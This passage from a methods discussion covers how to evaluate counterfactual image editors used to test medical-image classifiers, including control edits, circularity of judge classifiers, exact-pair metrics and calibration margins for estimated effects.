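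Matching the edits in size also changed what was tested, because with λ at 0.12 the alpha edit only slightly weakened its band, while the control edit removed its band completely. A latent that reacts only when alpha disappears would respond to the full edit but perhaps not to the matched one. Using the full edits and correcting the ratio for size afterwards does not solve this, because the result depends on how size is measured. Dividing the full responses by the distance the signal moved gives a ratio of 1.32, but dividing them by the energy removed gives 0.28, which would mean that the latents respond less to alpha than to the control.

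The same confound can arise when an editor paints out a drain, because repainting a long strip of lung may disturb a classifier whatever the strip contained. A suitable control is to repaint a drain-free strip of the same size, with a similar change in the pixels. If the control moves the logit by 0.5 and removing the drain moves it by 0.6, the drain's own effect is uncertain. The EEG study did not measure any classifier's output, so it does not show how far such a confound would bias R.

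### Judging an edit with another classifier

Without an original to compare against, researchers often train another classifier to judge whether an edit has worked. This can be circular. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned their generator so that attribute predictors would give the requested answers for its images, then measured success with predictors of the same kind. On brain scans edited to change the patient's sex, the predictor's AUC rose from about 0.82 before fine-tuning to 0.99 after. The edits may have improved, or the generator may have learned which small changes produce the requested predictions.

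An independently trained judge can still make the same mistake as the editor. If drains and collapsed lungs occur together in the data, a drain detector used as the judge may learn to treat a collapsed lung as evidence of a drain. It would then reject a perfect edit that removes only the drain, and accept one that leaves the drain and re-expands the lung.

Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, had the exact answers against which to test a judge. They simulated brain scans of 2,002 people by deforming a template, and made two versions of each, identical except for a small deformation in one region. They trained two generators, called MACAW and HVAE, to add the deformation to a scan without it. Let z be the true change in the pixels and z̃ the change that the generator made. They scored each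 edit by

E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖²

A = √(‖z̃‖² − E²‖z‖²)

E measures how much of the intended change the generator made, and A measures the size of everything else it changed. A perfect edit has E = 1 and A = 0. If the true change is (1, 0) and the generator makes the change (0.9, 0.5), E is 0.9 and A is 0.5.

HVAE's edits mostly had an E close to 1, while MACAW's edits varied more in E and had a larger A. In one example scan from Stanley and colleagues, MACAW altered pixels throughout the brain. Yet a classifier trained to detect the deformation accepted 98.0% of MACAW's edits and only 83.9% of HVAE's, rejecting some HVAE edits that made almost exactly the intended change. The same classifier recognised the deformation in every true scan, so testing it on those scans would not have revealed the problem.

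Human judges avoid some of these errors. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used text prompts to add diseases to normal chest radiographs. A radiologist and a trainee assessed 800 of the edited images and found 93% realistic. For the six diseases that the researchers kept for later tests, the readers saw the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. But the study did not show them any real radiographs, so it is unclear how many of those they would have called realistic.

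The readers also saw enlarged hearts that had not been requested. These appeared in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies heart disease, and in 35% to 50% of the images for every other condition. The main finding was that adding one disease raised four diagnostic models' scores for others, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as evidence of shortcuts. But a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct, because the heart in the edited image often was enlarged. Cooke and colleagues did account for the readers' counts when they tested their own model, which they had trained on edited images.

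Cooke and colleagues also used networks to measure how similar each edited radiograph was to the patient's original. As a reference, they used real follow-up radiographs of patients who had since developed the disease. The edited images were closer to the originals than the real follow-ups were when measured with one network, but further away when measured with another. They add that edits may contain changes too subtle for readers to see, and a diagnostic classifier could respond to them.

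### Calibrating an editor on inserted patterns

An exact pair makes it possible to test an editor without a judge. The experimenter takes photographs without rulers that played no part in training the editor, draws a ruler on each and stores the originals. He gives the editor only the marked copies. Then he runs the diagnostic classifier five times per photograph:

1. on the stored original,
2. on the marked copy,
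3. on the edited copy,
4. on the marked copy with the feature reset to its value on the stored original,
5. on the marked copy with the feature reset to its value on the edited copy.

These runs give T and M, the errors a and b, and both the true and the estimated R. Comparing only the outputs can miss errors that cancel. Suppose the editor leaves the ruler feature slightly too high, which adds 0.4 to the logit, and blurs the lesion, which subtracts 0.4. The output on the edited photograph is still correct at 0.4, and so is the estimated T of 2.0. But the run with the feature reset gives 1.3 instead of 0.9, so the estimated R is 0.55 instead of 0.75. Comparing the feature's value on the two versions would show that it was too high, and comparing the other latents would show what else the editor changed.

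The results also give a margin of error for the estimated R. With 200 calibration photographs, the experimenter sorts the absolute differences between estimated and true R from smallest to largest and takes the 191st. For another photograph from the same population, with a ruler drawn in the same way, there is at least a 95% probability that the error will be no larger than this. Any effect floor in this calculation has to use the estimated T, because the true T is unknown for the photographs that need the margin.

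If the margin is 0.12 and the estimated R for a drawn ruler is 0.70, the true value is probably between 0.58 and 0.82. For a clinic photograph that already had a ruler in it, the same range holds only if the editor makes similar errors on real rulers. The editor may do better on drawn rulers because their sharp edges are easy to find, or worse because its training data contained none.

An editor trained on hospital radiographs may have learned that lungs without chest drains are usually healthy, and so may erase the signs of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) when it removes a drain. Calibration on healthy patients can't detect this error, because their radiographs have no such signs to erase. The experimenter should also draw drains on radiographs of patients with an untreated pneumothorax and check that the collapse is still visible after the editor removes them. Even then, treated patients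 may differ from untreated ones in ways that affect the editor.

None of these studies made the full comparison. Weng et al. and Xing et al. measured how edits changed a diagnostic classifier's output, but had no originals to check the edits against. Stanley et al. came closest because they had exact pairs, but they compared pixels and a judge's answers, and their generators added a pattern instead of removing one. Their method also works for removal. The simulated scans already contain a second deformation, in another part of the brain, that separates two classes, so researchers could train a diagnostic classifier on them and measure how much each generator's errors change the classifier's output, its latents and R.
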